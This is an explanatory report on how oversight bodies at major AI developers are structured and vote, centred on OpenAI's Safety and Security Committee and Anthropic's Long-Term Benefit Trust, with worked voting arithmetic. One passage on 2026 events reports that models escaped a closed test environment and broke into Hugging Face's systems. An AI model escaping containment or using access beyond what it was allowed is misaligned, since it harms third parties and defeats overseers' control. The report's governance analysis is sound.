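# Oversight boards for AI developers and how authority is divided among their members

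## What the oversight bodies are and what each can do

Companies that build the most capable AI systems have several kinds of group to check their decisions: boards of directors, committees of those boards, trusts, advisory boards and internal safety councils. The term "oversight body" covers all of them, though some can replace a chief executive and others can only give advice.

The difference matters when a company has finished a new model (the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot) and tests suggest that people could use it to break into computer networks. It affects who can stop the release and whether that person can act alone.

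*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, decides whether to release a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone acting in his place then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, can still require the company to hold the model back. Altman can therefore stop a release alone by not approving it, but the committee's members can stop one only by acting together.

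The position at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and went public on 19 November 2026, is less clear. Stokel-Walker found no clear answer in the company's prospectus, and Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit requirement that such decisions go to the board. Anthropic's directors could presumably vote to stop a release, since company law puts managers under the board's direction. But that general power does not establish who must bring the matter to them, or when.

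### Five kinds of body

Company law requires a corporation to have a board of directors, which holds legal authority over the company and acts by vote. The founders name the first directors and shareholders elect their successors, unless the company's charter gives that right to someone else. The board's decisions bind the whole company, and it can replace the chief executive. Its weak point is limited access to information. Many directors work part-time and depend on what managers tell them, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier observed in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023).

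Boards often delegate part of their work to a committee of a few directors. The full board creates the committee, chooses its members and can usually dissolve it. Within its remit, the committee's decisions bind the company as the full board's would. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is unusual because it belongs to the nonprofit's board rather than the board of the company it oversees, so the company cannot dissolve it. Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, published the committee's powers when Delaware's attorney general finished reviewing OpenAI's restructuring. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

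Anthropic's main addition is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which holds a special class of stock that elects directors and has no economic value. The company set up the trust, and its founders helped choose the first trustees. Sitting trustees now choose new ones in consultation with the company, as Anthropic described when it announced the appointment of the lawyer Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Electing directors is the trustees' only binding power, so they cannot order the company to hold back a model. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic promised them notice of certain major actions and said it did not expect them to intervene day to day.

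An outside advisory board consists of people who do not work for the company. The company creates it, by contract or by simple invitation, and normally appoints at least the first members. Its advice is seldom binding. The one exception that Schuett and colleagues found in 2023 was Meta's Oversight Board, whose 22 members could overrule Meta on what stays up on Facebook and Instagram. That power covers posts, not AI models, and it rests on a contract, so the worst legal consequence for a company that defies such a board is liability for breach. In *Tying Tech to the Mast* (September 2026), Nossel, a member of that board, draws on the experience to assess what effective oversight of AI would require.

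An internal safety council consists of employees. Management sets it up, picks its members and can disband it at will, so its conclusions are only recommendations. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is one example. Another was Microsoft's AETHER Committee, which had 20 members and advised the company's leadership when Schuett and colleagues described it. The Institutional Review Committee at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Such councils have little legal standing, but their members usually know more than outsiders because they have contacts across the company. An outside board has to rely on public information and whatever the company decides to share.

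### The legal forms behind them

In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the directors, who run the business for the benefit of the company and its shareholders. Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX all take this form. But a corporation can issue several classes of shares with different voting rights, so a founder with a minority of the stock can keep most of the votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) places Anthropic in that tradition. Anthropic's filing creates five classes of common stock and offers one of them to the public.

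A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a PBC whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. PBC status does not by itself change who elects the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the trust as a supplement to the basic PBC.

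OpenAI combines a PBC with a nonprofit that controls it. A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors serve a charitable purpose, supervised by state attorneys general, and commonly choose their own successors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held only 26% of the operating company, OpenAI Group, but it appoints all of that company's directors and can replace them at any time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, this control comes from special voting rights that only the Foundation holds, so it does not depend on the size of the stake.

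The remaining form is the purpose trust. Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can take a careless trustee to court. A purpose trust has a stated aim instead. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust that holds shares. Meta's Oversight Board also uses a purpose trust, but that one holds money. Meta funds the trust, the trust funds a limited liability company, and that company contracts with the board's members. Paying for several years in advance made it harder for Meta to use the budget as leverage, though it also appoints the trustees.

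### Duties, and who can act alone

Directors and trustees owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and with care for the company, beneficiary or purpose they serve. A director may breach the duty of loyalty by steering a contract to a relative's firm, or the duty of care by approving a risky release without looking at the test results. An outside adviser with no vote usually has only the duties set out in a contract.

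The directors' duty depends on the organisation's legal form. In an ordinary corporation, they owe it to the company and its shareholders. In a PBC, they must strike the three-way balance, and in a nonprofit or a purpose trust, the purpose comes first. OpenAI Group has an exception that bears directly on dangerous models. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the parallel Delaware terms, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security.

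That exception matters because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and so owe duties to both. Those duties can conflict on questions of price or fundraising, but on safety both require directors to serve the mission, at least in law. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, doubted that the law settles the matter and told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

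Most of these powers are joint powers, which members can use only together, by the vote their rules require. A single director who thinks a model is dangerous can ask for papers, argue and vote, but cannot order a halt. An individual power is one that a named person or office-holder can use without a vote, such as Altman's power to approve a release. Non-voting observers have neither kind of power. They can attend meetings and see papers, but they take no part in decisions. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its board and to the SSC. He can vote on both, but he is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

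A power that members must exercise jointly protects against one person's bad judgement, but it is slower to use and fails if nobody can assemble the votes. One member acting alone can decide quickly and leaves no doubt about who decided, but the outcome then depends entirely on that person. Joint powers also depend on the members' character. Frazier called the choice of five people to oversee Anthropic "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

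A board can also act by vote while a single shareholder has the power to choose all its directors. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares that carry ten votes each and whose holders elect a majority of the board. Elon Musk controls that class, and also enough of the combined vote to decide who fills the other seats.

### Five design questions

Schuett and Reuel, with Carlier, wrote the first systematic treatment of how an AI developer might design such a body. They did not start from nothing. They credit a white paper by the consultancy Accenture with identifying key questions, but found it short on breadth and depth, and they knew of no earlier work on how particular design choices would reduce risk. Their subject is the "ethics board", a collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, though their questions fit trusts and board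 committees nearly as well. There are five:

- What are the body's responsibilities? It might advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, support risk assessments, review how the company manages risk, interpret the company's ethics principles, or give whistleblowers someone to contact.
- What is its legal structure? An external body can bind the company by contract and is more independent. An internal one learns more and is easier to abolish.
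- Who are its members, who appoints them and how do they leave? The authors think a bad first round of appointments can sink the whole body, and cite an external council that Google shut down a week after announcing it.
- How does it decide, and do its decisions bind? This takes in majorities, the smallest number of members who must take part, and whether the company can override the result.
- What resources does it have? It needs money, information and access to outside experts, and each can make it dependent on the company it checks.

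Schuett and colleagues saw an ethics board as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates the work of other parts of the company, and they expected few companies to accept a board with binding powers. They also noted that procedural rules can decide outcomes, because a board that needs too large a majority will tend not to act.

The paper left for further research the idea that a company might let its ethics board appoint one or more directors. Anthropic made public a trust with that power the same year. During its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI negotiated its legal structure with the attorneys general of two states and ended up with a committee that can halt a release. That is a stronger power than the paper predicted many companies would concede, although OpenAI conceded it to the attorneys general because it wanted them not to object, and not on its own initiative.

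Events in 2026 raised the most questions about the SSC's responsibilities and resources. In July OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during training and testing and before any release. A power to halt releases does not clearly cover such an incident, and a duty to review how the company manages risk would fit it better. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, says OpenAI has never publicly described what counts as a "safety and security" matter for the SSC. The group also found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, even though all the SSC's members are part-time directors. Such staff may exist, but without public evidence outsiders cannot judge whether the committee could have caught the problem.

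### Six developers compared

OpenAI and Anthropic have bodies designed with AI risk in mind. Both bodies can be challenged. At Anthropic, for instance, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). At Google, Meta and Microsoft, the ordinary board of directors has the final legal authority. SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, also has an ordinary board, but AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) put Musk's share of the votes at more than 82% on the eve of the company's stock market listing. Musk is also its chief executive, chief technology officer and board chairman.

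Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Google, Meta, SpaceX, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. The committee would review compliance with an accord the six companies signed with the White House in September. The pledges are voluntary, and Microsoft did not sign.

| Company | Main oversight body | Strongest formal power | Who appoints it |
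|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation's board, with its Safety and Security Committee | The board appoints and removes every company director; the committee can halt a release | The Foundation's directors choose the committee's members and, as is usual in a nonprofit, new directors |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of seven directors | Sitting trustees, in consultation with the company |
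| Google | Board of directors of its parent, Alphabet | Directing management and replacing the chief executive | Shareholders; the founders' shares carry extra votes |
| Meta | Board of directors (the separate Oversight Board rules on content only) | Directing management and replacing the chief executive | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry extra votes |
| Microsoft | Board of directors | Directing management and replacing the chief executive | Shareholders |
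| SpaceX, including xAI | Board of directors, with Musk as chairman | Directing management, under a shareholder who can replace the directors | Shareholders, among whom Musk has enough votes to decide every seat |

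## How members' votes become one decision

Members hold most of the powers in the table above jointly, so each of those powers needs a rule for turning several votes into one decision. The rule can matter as much as the members' opinions, because the same four people could, without changing their views, stop a release under one rule and allow it under another. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the starting point is Delaware law, since both companies are incorporated there.

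### How directors vote

Section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* contains the default rules for boards. A quorum, the minimum number of directors who must take part for a decision to be valid, is by default a majority of all the directors. Once there is a quorum, a majority of the directors present can bind the company. A company can require a higher number for the quorum or the vote in its certificate of incorporation (the charter it files with the state) or its bylaws (its internal rules). It can also lower the quorum, but not below a third of the directors. A nonprofit may go lower if its certificate allows.

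On a seven-member board, then, four directors make a quorum and three of them can decide, so three directors could approve a risky release while the fourth objects and the other three are absent. With the lowest quorum the statute permits, three directors could meet and two could decide. Directors who join by telephone count as present if everyone can hear everyone else.

Under Delaware law, a motion needs a majority of the directors present, not just of the votes cast, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. If four directors attend and two vote in favour, one votes against and one abstains, the motion fails.

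A board can also act without meeting, but only if every director consents in writing or electronically. If one director withholds consent, the others must meet to pass the proposal. They can still outvote the objector, but the objector can argue against the proposal before the vote. That may be the most useful procedural right available to a director who is alone in thinking a model dangerous.

One director ordinarily cannot bind the company, even as the only one left on the board. *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley* (Laster, 2020), a ruling of Delaware's Court of Chancery, concerned a director who had tried. Applied Energetics, a struggling defence technology company, had three board seats. After two resignations only George Farley remained, and at least six people declined his invitations to join. He issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary of $150,000 a year. His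 lawyers had told him that one signature was enough if the board had only one member.

Laster held that the board still had three seats, so its quorum was two. As the only director left, Farley could not meet that quorum, nor could he act alone by unanimous written consent. His actions were invalid, although the court had the power to validate them afterwards. Under this ruling, if four of seven directors resigned in protest over a release, the three who stayed could not validly vote to stop it until they had filled a seat.

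A Delaware board may delegate almost any of its powers to a committee of one or more directors. The exceptions are changes to the bylaws and most matters that by law require a shareholder vote, such as a merger. The board can therefore, by resolution, let one director alone exercise a power that the board would otherwise exercise jointly. Larger committees follow much the same voting rules as the full board, so two members of a three-member committee make a quorum, and if only those two attend, both must agree.

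The certificate of incorporation may also give some directors more votes than others, which bylaws alone cannot do. Unless the company provides otherwise, the extra votes also count in committees. Every "majority" then means a majority of votes, not of directors, so finding out how power is divided on a board requires reading the certificate as well as counting the seats.

### How trustees vote

Under the old common-law rule, the trustees of a private trust had to be unanimous, so any one of them could block any decision. Trustees of a charitable trust could act by majority.

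Section 703 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many American states have adopted with changes, dropped the unanimity rule and lets trustees who cannot all agree act by majority. Each trustee must still take part unless absent, ill or disqualified, and none may delegate to another trustee a function that the trust's creator reasonably expected them to perform together. A board of directors faces no such limit on delegation when it sets up a committee of one.

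The current Delaware Code requires two trustees to act together and three or more to act by majority, unless the trust's own document provides otherwise. The earlier wording, in the Delaware Code's *Cofiduciaries and co-nonfiduciaries* (2025), let three or more trustees act by majority but did not mention trusts with exactly two. The change applies to trusts regardless of when their founders created them, according to the law firm Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026).

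Delaware trust law by default requires a majority of all the trustees, whereas company law requires only a majority of the directors who attend. On a five-member board, three directors make a quorum and two of them can decide, but on a five-member trust, three must agree however many attend. Vacancies also affect the two bodies differently. If a trust shrinks from five members to two, both must agree, so either can block a decision.

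### Ties and defaults

Suppose four members of an oversight body vote on whether a model is safe to release, and they split 2–2. Under an approval rule, the company can't release the model until the body votes yes, so the tie blocks the release. Under an objection rule, the company can release the model unless the body votes no, so the release goes ahead.

Delaware's voting rules do not determine which of these applies. A motion fails if only half the directors present support it, so a 2–2 vote would defeat a motion to release the model and would also defeat a motion to hold it back. The outcome then depends on what the company may do without a board decision. A power to halt releases, such as the one held by OpenAI's SSC, works as an objection rule unless another rule forbids release before the committee finishes its review.

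*How to design an AI ethics board* warns that too high a majority or quorum biases a board towards inaction, but the effect of inaction depends on the voting rule. If a model needs the board's approval, inaction holds back its release, whereas if the model can be released unless the board objects, inaction lets the release go ahead. A member who is absent or abstains because the evidence is unclear therefore helps to delay a release under an approval rule and to permit it under an objection rule.

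An odd number of seats prevents ties only while every member attends and votes. If one member resigns, falls ill or must abstain because of a conflict of interest, the number of voters becomes even. Some bodies therefore give one person a casting vote. Others can go to court. Under the West Virginia Code's *Cotrustees* provision, if no majority of trustees agrees, any trustee may ask a judge to direct what the trust should do. A court may take weeks, which is a bigger problem for an AI release planned within days than for a property sale.

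Notice periods can also determine a decision. When Schuett and colleagues described Meta's Oversight Board, its bylaws required eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting and two days' notice of a remote one, except in an imminent emergency. Under an objection rule, where a launch goes ahead unless the board objects, a company that tells the board only the day before may avoid a vote because the members have too little time to meet.

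### Who is decisive on a seven-seat board

Counting votes shows how much difference a tie-break makes. A director is decisive when, given how the others vote, the motion passes with that director's support and fails without it.

If all seven members of a full board are present and a motion needs four votes, a director is decisive only when exactly three of the other six vote in favour. Those six can each vote for or against, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. There are 20 ways to choose three people out of six, so each director is decisive in 20 of the 64 patterns, or 31%.

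Now leave one seat empty and let the chief executive, who is also a director, break ties. Anthropic was in this position in October 2026, before its listing, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The five other directors can vote in 32 ways:

| Other directors in favour | Number of ways | If the chief executive votes for | If the chief executive votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
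| 0 | 1 | Fails, 1–5 | Fails, 0–6 |
| 1 | 5 | Fails, 2–4 | Fails, 1–5 |
| 2 | 10 | Tie, 3–3: passes | Fails, 2–4 |
| 3 | 10 | Passes, 4–2 | Tie, 3–3: fails |
| 4 | 5 | Passes, 5–1 | Passes, 4–2 |
| 5 | 1 | Passes, 6–0 | Passes, 5–1 |

The chief executive's vote changes the result in the two middle rows, which together make up 20 of the 32 patterns, or 62.5%.

For any other director, the count depends on how the chief executive votes. If the chief executive is in favour, three votes are enough, so the director is decisive when exactly one of the four remaining colleagues is in favour. If the chief executive is against, the motion needs four votes, so the director is decisive when exactly three of those colleagues are in favour. Each case can happen in four ways, so the director is decisive in 8 of the 32 possible combinations of the others' votes, or 25%.

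The tie-break, not the vacancy, doubles the chief executive's figure and lowers everyone else's. If six directors sat without a tie-break, a motion would still need four votes, and each director would be decisive in 10 of 32 patterns, the same 31% as on the full board. The tie-break works exactly like a second vote for the chief executive, so the six directors have seven votes between them and a motion needs four to pass. With two of those votes, the chief executive is decisive two and a half times as often as a colleague with one.

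These figures treat every pattern of votes as equally likely, but directors on real boards agree most of the time, and some are natural allies. Alliances can make the imbalance larger. If one colleague always votes with the chief executive on the six-member board, the pair determines the outcome in 14 of the 16 ways the other four can vote. The count also measures only the voting power that the rule gives each director, so it leaves out the influence directors gain by persuading each other and the influence of whoever writes the agenda or briefs the members.

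### How many objections should stop a release?

A second example accounts for how well members judge. Five members review each release, and each objects to a dangerous model with probability 0.7 and to a safe one with probability 0.1. They judge independently, so one member's mistake does not make another's more likely. The board must decide how many objections should be enough to stop a release.

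If one objection is enough to block a release, a dangerous model gets through only when all five members miss the danger. That happens 0.24% of the time (0.3 multiplied by itself five times), so the body stops 99.8% of dangerous releases. But a safe model gets through only when no member objects, which happens 59% of the time, so the body also stops 41% of safe releases. If all five must object, the body stops 17% of dangerous releases (0.7 multiplied by itself five times) and almost no safe ones.

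The chance that a majority objects is the sum of the chances of exactly three, four and five objections. For a dangerous model these are 31%, 36% and 17%, which add up to 84%. The first two columns of figures below give the results for every possible threshold. The last two give the results if, half the time, all five members share a single judgement instead of forming their own.

| Objections needed to stop | Dangerous releases stopped | Safe releases stopped | Dangerous stopped, half shared | Safe stopped, half shared |
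|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 41% | 85% | 25% |
| 2 | 97% | 8% | 83% | 9% |
| 3 (majority) | 84% | 0.9% | 77% | 5% |
| 4 | 53% | 0.05% | 61% | 5% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 17% | 0.001% | 43% | 5% |

A single reviewer would stop 70% of dangerous releases and 10% of safe ones. A majority vote of independent members would stop more of the dangerous releases and fewer of the safe ones, which is the main argument for using a group.

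Whether a majority is the best threshold depends on how common dangerous models are and how much worse it is to release one than to hold back a safe one. If one release in ten is dangerous, lowering the number of objections needed to stop a release from three to two makes sense when a dangerous release is at least five times as bad as a wrongful halt. Lowering it from two to one makes sense only if a dangerous release is about a hundred times as bad. People who fear a catastrophe may well accept that ratio. But for less extreme risks, letting any two members stop a release looks better than majority rule or giving every member a veto. The majority default in company law is not a reason to keep the threshold at three.

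If one of the five members is absent and the other four decide by majority, they can split 2–2, which happens with 26% of dangerous models. Under an approval rule, a tie stops the release, and the board catches 92% of dangerous models. Under an objection rule, a tie lets the release through, and the board catches 65%. However, the approval rule also stops 5% of safe models, compared with 0.4% under the objection rule. For a board that meets at short notice and seldom has all its members present, the choice between these rules may matter more than who the fifth member is.

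### Condorcet's theorem and the unilateralist's curse

The majority's advantage in this example illustrates a result that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out its modern form. A group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. If each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the members' errors are independent, then a majority is more likely to be right than a single member. The majority's reliability rises toward certainty as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties).

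The same reasoning applies to a coin slightly weighted towards the correct side. One toss is weak evidence, but over a thousand tosses the correct side will almost certainly come up more often. The five reviewers meet the condition, since each correctly judges 70% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines what happens when any one member of a group can act for all of them without a vote. Its examples include a scientist who reveals a dangerous discovery that most colleagues wanted to keep secret. All the members want what is best, but each estimates the value of the action with some random error. The action goes ahead if even one member thinks it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate. The larger the group, the further that estimate is likely to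 be above the true value.

Bostrom and colleagues model a group in which each member estimates an action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Each estimate equals the true value plus an error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is V, the chance that at least one of N members goes ahead is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ, where F gives the probability that an error falls below a given number. For an action with a true value of −1, a lone decision-maker would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time, and at least one of five people who can each act alone would do so 58% of the time, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. They describe it as the obverse of Condorcet's theorem because the highest estimate becomes less accurate as the group grows, while the average becomes more accurate.

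The bottom row of the table shows the curse. If all five members must object to stop a release, any one of them can in effect release the model by not objecting, and 83% of dangerous models are released. The top row shows the reverse problem, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as formally equivalent. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. When any member can block an initiative, the most pessimistic estimate decides, and good initiatives fail too often. In the table, one objection is enough to stop a release, and 41% of safe models are stopped.

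The two errors count equally in the mathematics, but wrongly releasing a model is often worse in practice than wrongly halting one. A company can release a wrongly halted model next month, but it cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. This is a reason to tolerate more mistaken halts than the mathematics would recommend, at least where a halt is temporary and someone has to review it.

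One remedy in the paper is majority voting, which comes close to the best achievable result in the five-person simulation because it follows the median opinion and ignores the extremes. Another is to let one person decide, chosen by any arbitrary rule, such as picking the tallest. This also removes the curse, since the group no longer acts on its most extreme member's view, but it leaves the group exposed to the chosen person's mistakes.

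A third remedy is for each member to demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In a version of the model where actions are as likely to be good as bad, each of two people should act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 0.54, and each of four only if they estimate it to be above 1. On a board where any member can stop a release, a member who wanted to object would first ask why nobody else had.

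A serious objection to this kind of restraint is that many people who defied their colleagues now look right. "The Unilateralist's Curse" raises this objection itself and discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with the same access would presumably have voted against it. The paper replies that successful defiance may simply be more memorable than failed defiance, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra unilateral action did them good. Neither reply shows whether an AI company's board defers too much or too little. A board whose members depend on management for information and reappointment may already be too reluctant to object, and advising its members to defer to one another would make that worse.

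### Where the assumptions fail

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe it as "notoriously violated". Secret ballots do not make votes independent, because people who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake for the same reason. Directors reviewing a model usually read the same test results, summarized by the same managers. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on such reports, so they have little legal reason to commission their own.

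The last two columns of the table show that when members share one judgement half the time, a single objection stops 85% of dangerous releases instead of 99.8%. The share that get through rises from about one in 400 to about one in seven. Whenever the judgement is shared, a hundred people are no better than one, so in this model no number of members can catch more than 85% of dangerous releases. This fits the amended theorem that Dietrich and Spiekermann prove, in which large groups are better than small ones but remain fallible. A second source of evidence, such as an outside test that management does not summarise, would probably help more than adding several members.

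Shared evidence can also be misleading, and then the second assumption fails as well. Suppose a model's dangers are so well hidden that each reviewer has only a 40% chance of objecting. A majority of five would stop the release 32% of the time, less often than a single reviewer would, because majority voting amplifies whatever tendency the members have, including a tendency to be wrong. If one objection were enough to stop the release, the board would still catch 92% of such models, provided the members judged independently. The case for a low threshold is therefore strongest for the dangers that reviewers find hardest to see.

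Deference to the chair has a similar effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a classic model in which members copy an opinion leader with some probability. If each of the other four reviewers copies the chair half the time and otherwise judges alone, a majority stops 73% of dangerous releases and 8% of safe ones. The chair alone would stop 70% and 10%, so such a five-member committee is hardly better than one person. Having members write down their views before the chair speaks is an easy precaution.

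Deliberation makes members' votes less independent because they come to share their reasons, but it usually leaves each member better informed. A director who understands the test results, for example, may explain to the others what they have missed. The risk is that a confident but mistaken member persuades everyone. If five members then voted the same way, no one could tell from the vote that they were all relying on one member's opinion.

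Strategic voting can be a problem even among members who all want the right decision. A member's vote matters only if it changes the outcome, so a careful member may ask what the others must believe in that case and vote accordingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a nine-member jury. A juror who believes the defendant is guilty reasons that their vote matters only if the other eight split 4–4. Four competent colleagues would then believe the defendant is innocent, so the juror concludes that it might be better to acquit. If every juror reasons this way, they acquit a defendant whom all of them think guilty.

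The strength of this argument depends on the voting rule. In the example of five reviewers, where one release in ten is dangerous, a member who sees signs of danger should put the risk at 44%. If one objection is enough to stop the release, that member's objection changes the outcome only if the other four saw nothing wrong, and in that case the risk is about 1%. A member who considers stopping a safe release as bad as allowing a dangerous one would therefore not object. If all five reason this way, nobody uses the veto and every release goes ahead.

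Members have more reason to vote honestly under majority voting. On a five-member board, one vote is decisive only when the other four split 2–2. In that case the risk is 81% if the fifth member sees danger and 17% if not, so each member does best by voting as they see it. When an objection must be unanimous, a member who sees nothing wrong is decisive only if the other four have all objected. That member should then object too, because four objections are very strong evidence of danger.

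It is doubtful that real people often reason this way. The argument assumes that everyone else votes sincerely, and it fails if they don't. Many people also care about voting honestly for its own sake. In a large electorate, that easily outweighs any strategic reason to vote otherwise, because one vote almost never decides the outcome. But in a committee of five under majority rule, each reviewer's vote is decisive for 26% of dangerous releases, so members have far more reason than ordinary voters to consider what their colleagues will do.

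## The power to choose directors: Anthropic's trust and its founders

Whoever chooses a board's directors influences what opinions they bring to a vote. At Anthropic, two small groups share this choice. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and a company owned by the seven co-founders has enough votes to elect the other three. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out before the listing that the two groups can together fill every seat. Public shareholders can vote, but they don't have enough votes to change who sits on the board as long as the founders agree among themselves.

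### From the trustees to the models

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it explained why it had made the trustees stockholders and not just advisers. In an American corporation, only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors who want to keep their seats have reason to please them, even in a public benefit corporation. Anthropic created "a different kind of stockholder" because it wanted most of its directors to answer to someone with no money at stake.

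The trustees' influence reaches the company's products in four steps:

1. The trustees vote among themselves. Under Delaware's default rule for trusts, three of the four now in office must agree.
2. They use the trust's single Class T share to elect or remove four directors.
3. The board supervises management by majority vote and can replace the chief executive.
4. Managers and staff decide how to build, train, release and price the Claude models.

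The trustees cannot give a director orders, because directors owe their duties to the company and must use their own judgement. If a director they elected votes against their wishes, the trustees can only remove that director and elect another.

The trust is much better suited to changing a company's direction over a year than to stopping one release. Suppose the trustees learn on Monday that management will release a model on Friday, and they think it is too dangerous. They can call the four directors they elected, and if all four agree, the board can vote 4–3 to hold the model back. If one disagrees, three trustees must agree to remove that director, find a willing replacement, elect them and get the board to meet, all before Friday.

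Under the 2023 plan, the trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed and the company raised more money. The board later grew to seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026.

According to Zinner, the final prospectus attaches an additional approval requirement to one of the four seats. If someone outside the trust can refuse that approval, the trustees fully control only three of the seven seats. They would still be the largest single influence on the board, but they could not form a majority without someone else's consent.

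### Who the trustees are

Four of the trust's five seats are filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, says Bernanke joined in July, while Lichtenberg says June. The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

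Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen their successors by majority vote. Each serves a one-year term and can be reappointed any number of times. The lawyers who designed the trust wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that short terms would make trustees reassess one another often. This gives trustees a regular chance to drop a colleague who does no work, but it also means that a trustee who keeps disagreeing with the rest needs their votes every year to stay.

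In the published descriptions, the company has a say in these appointments but no veto. The 2023 design required the trustees to consult the directors and the chief executive about new trustees and consider their views. In the final prospectus, as Zinner describes it, the trustees must give the board's Nominating and Governance Committee advance notice.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. She also chairs the board and is the sister of Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally expects companies to have an independent nominating committee. It exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic counts as one because of the trust's power over the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the October filing. The trust's power therefore legally allows a senior manager to sit on the committee that hears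 in advance whom the trustees plan to appoint.

When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it said that trustees hold no equity in the company and take no share of its profits. Without this rule, a trustee could lose a great deal of money by electing directors who delay a profitable model, since even a small holding would be valuable in a company worth well over a trillion dollars.

The ban on owning shares doesn't cover the jobs trustees take after they leave. Cuéllar went straight from helping to choose the company's directors to working for its managers, in the kind of job that usually comes with stock. Nothing suggests that the prospect affected his work as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason not to upset its leadership.

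The trustees' expertise has also changed. In the prospectus, Anthropic describes a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Shah is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. One of the others, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, left in 2024. None of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

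That may be enough for choosing directors, which mostly requires good judgement about people. The limitation matters more when the trustees have to judge a technical report on what a new model can do.

### What else the trustees can do

According to Popular AI, the October 2026 prospectus states that the trust and its trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. A few days before Anthropic filed it, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, stated that the trust could stop company decisions. It can do so only through the directors it elects, who can outvote the others. The prospectus is the better source on what trustees may do by themselves.

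Besides electing directors, the trustees have a right to advance notice of certain major actions. loops found two examples in the charter that was in force before the listing, which were transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. An earlier version gave the trustees five calendar days' notice of a share transfer of that size. The notice gives them time to talk to the directors they elected or, if five days is enough, to replace one, but it does not let them block the action.

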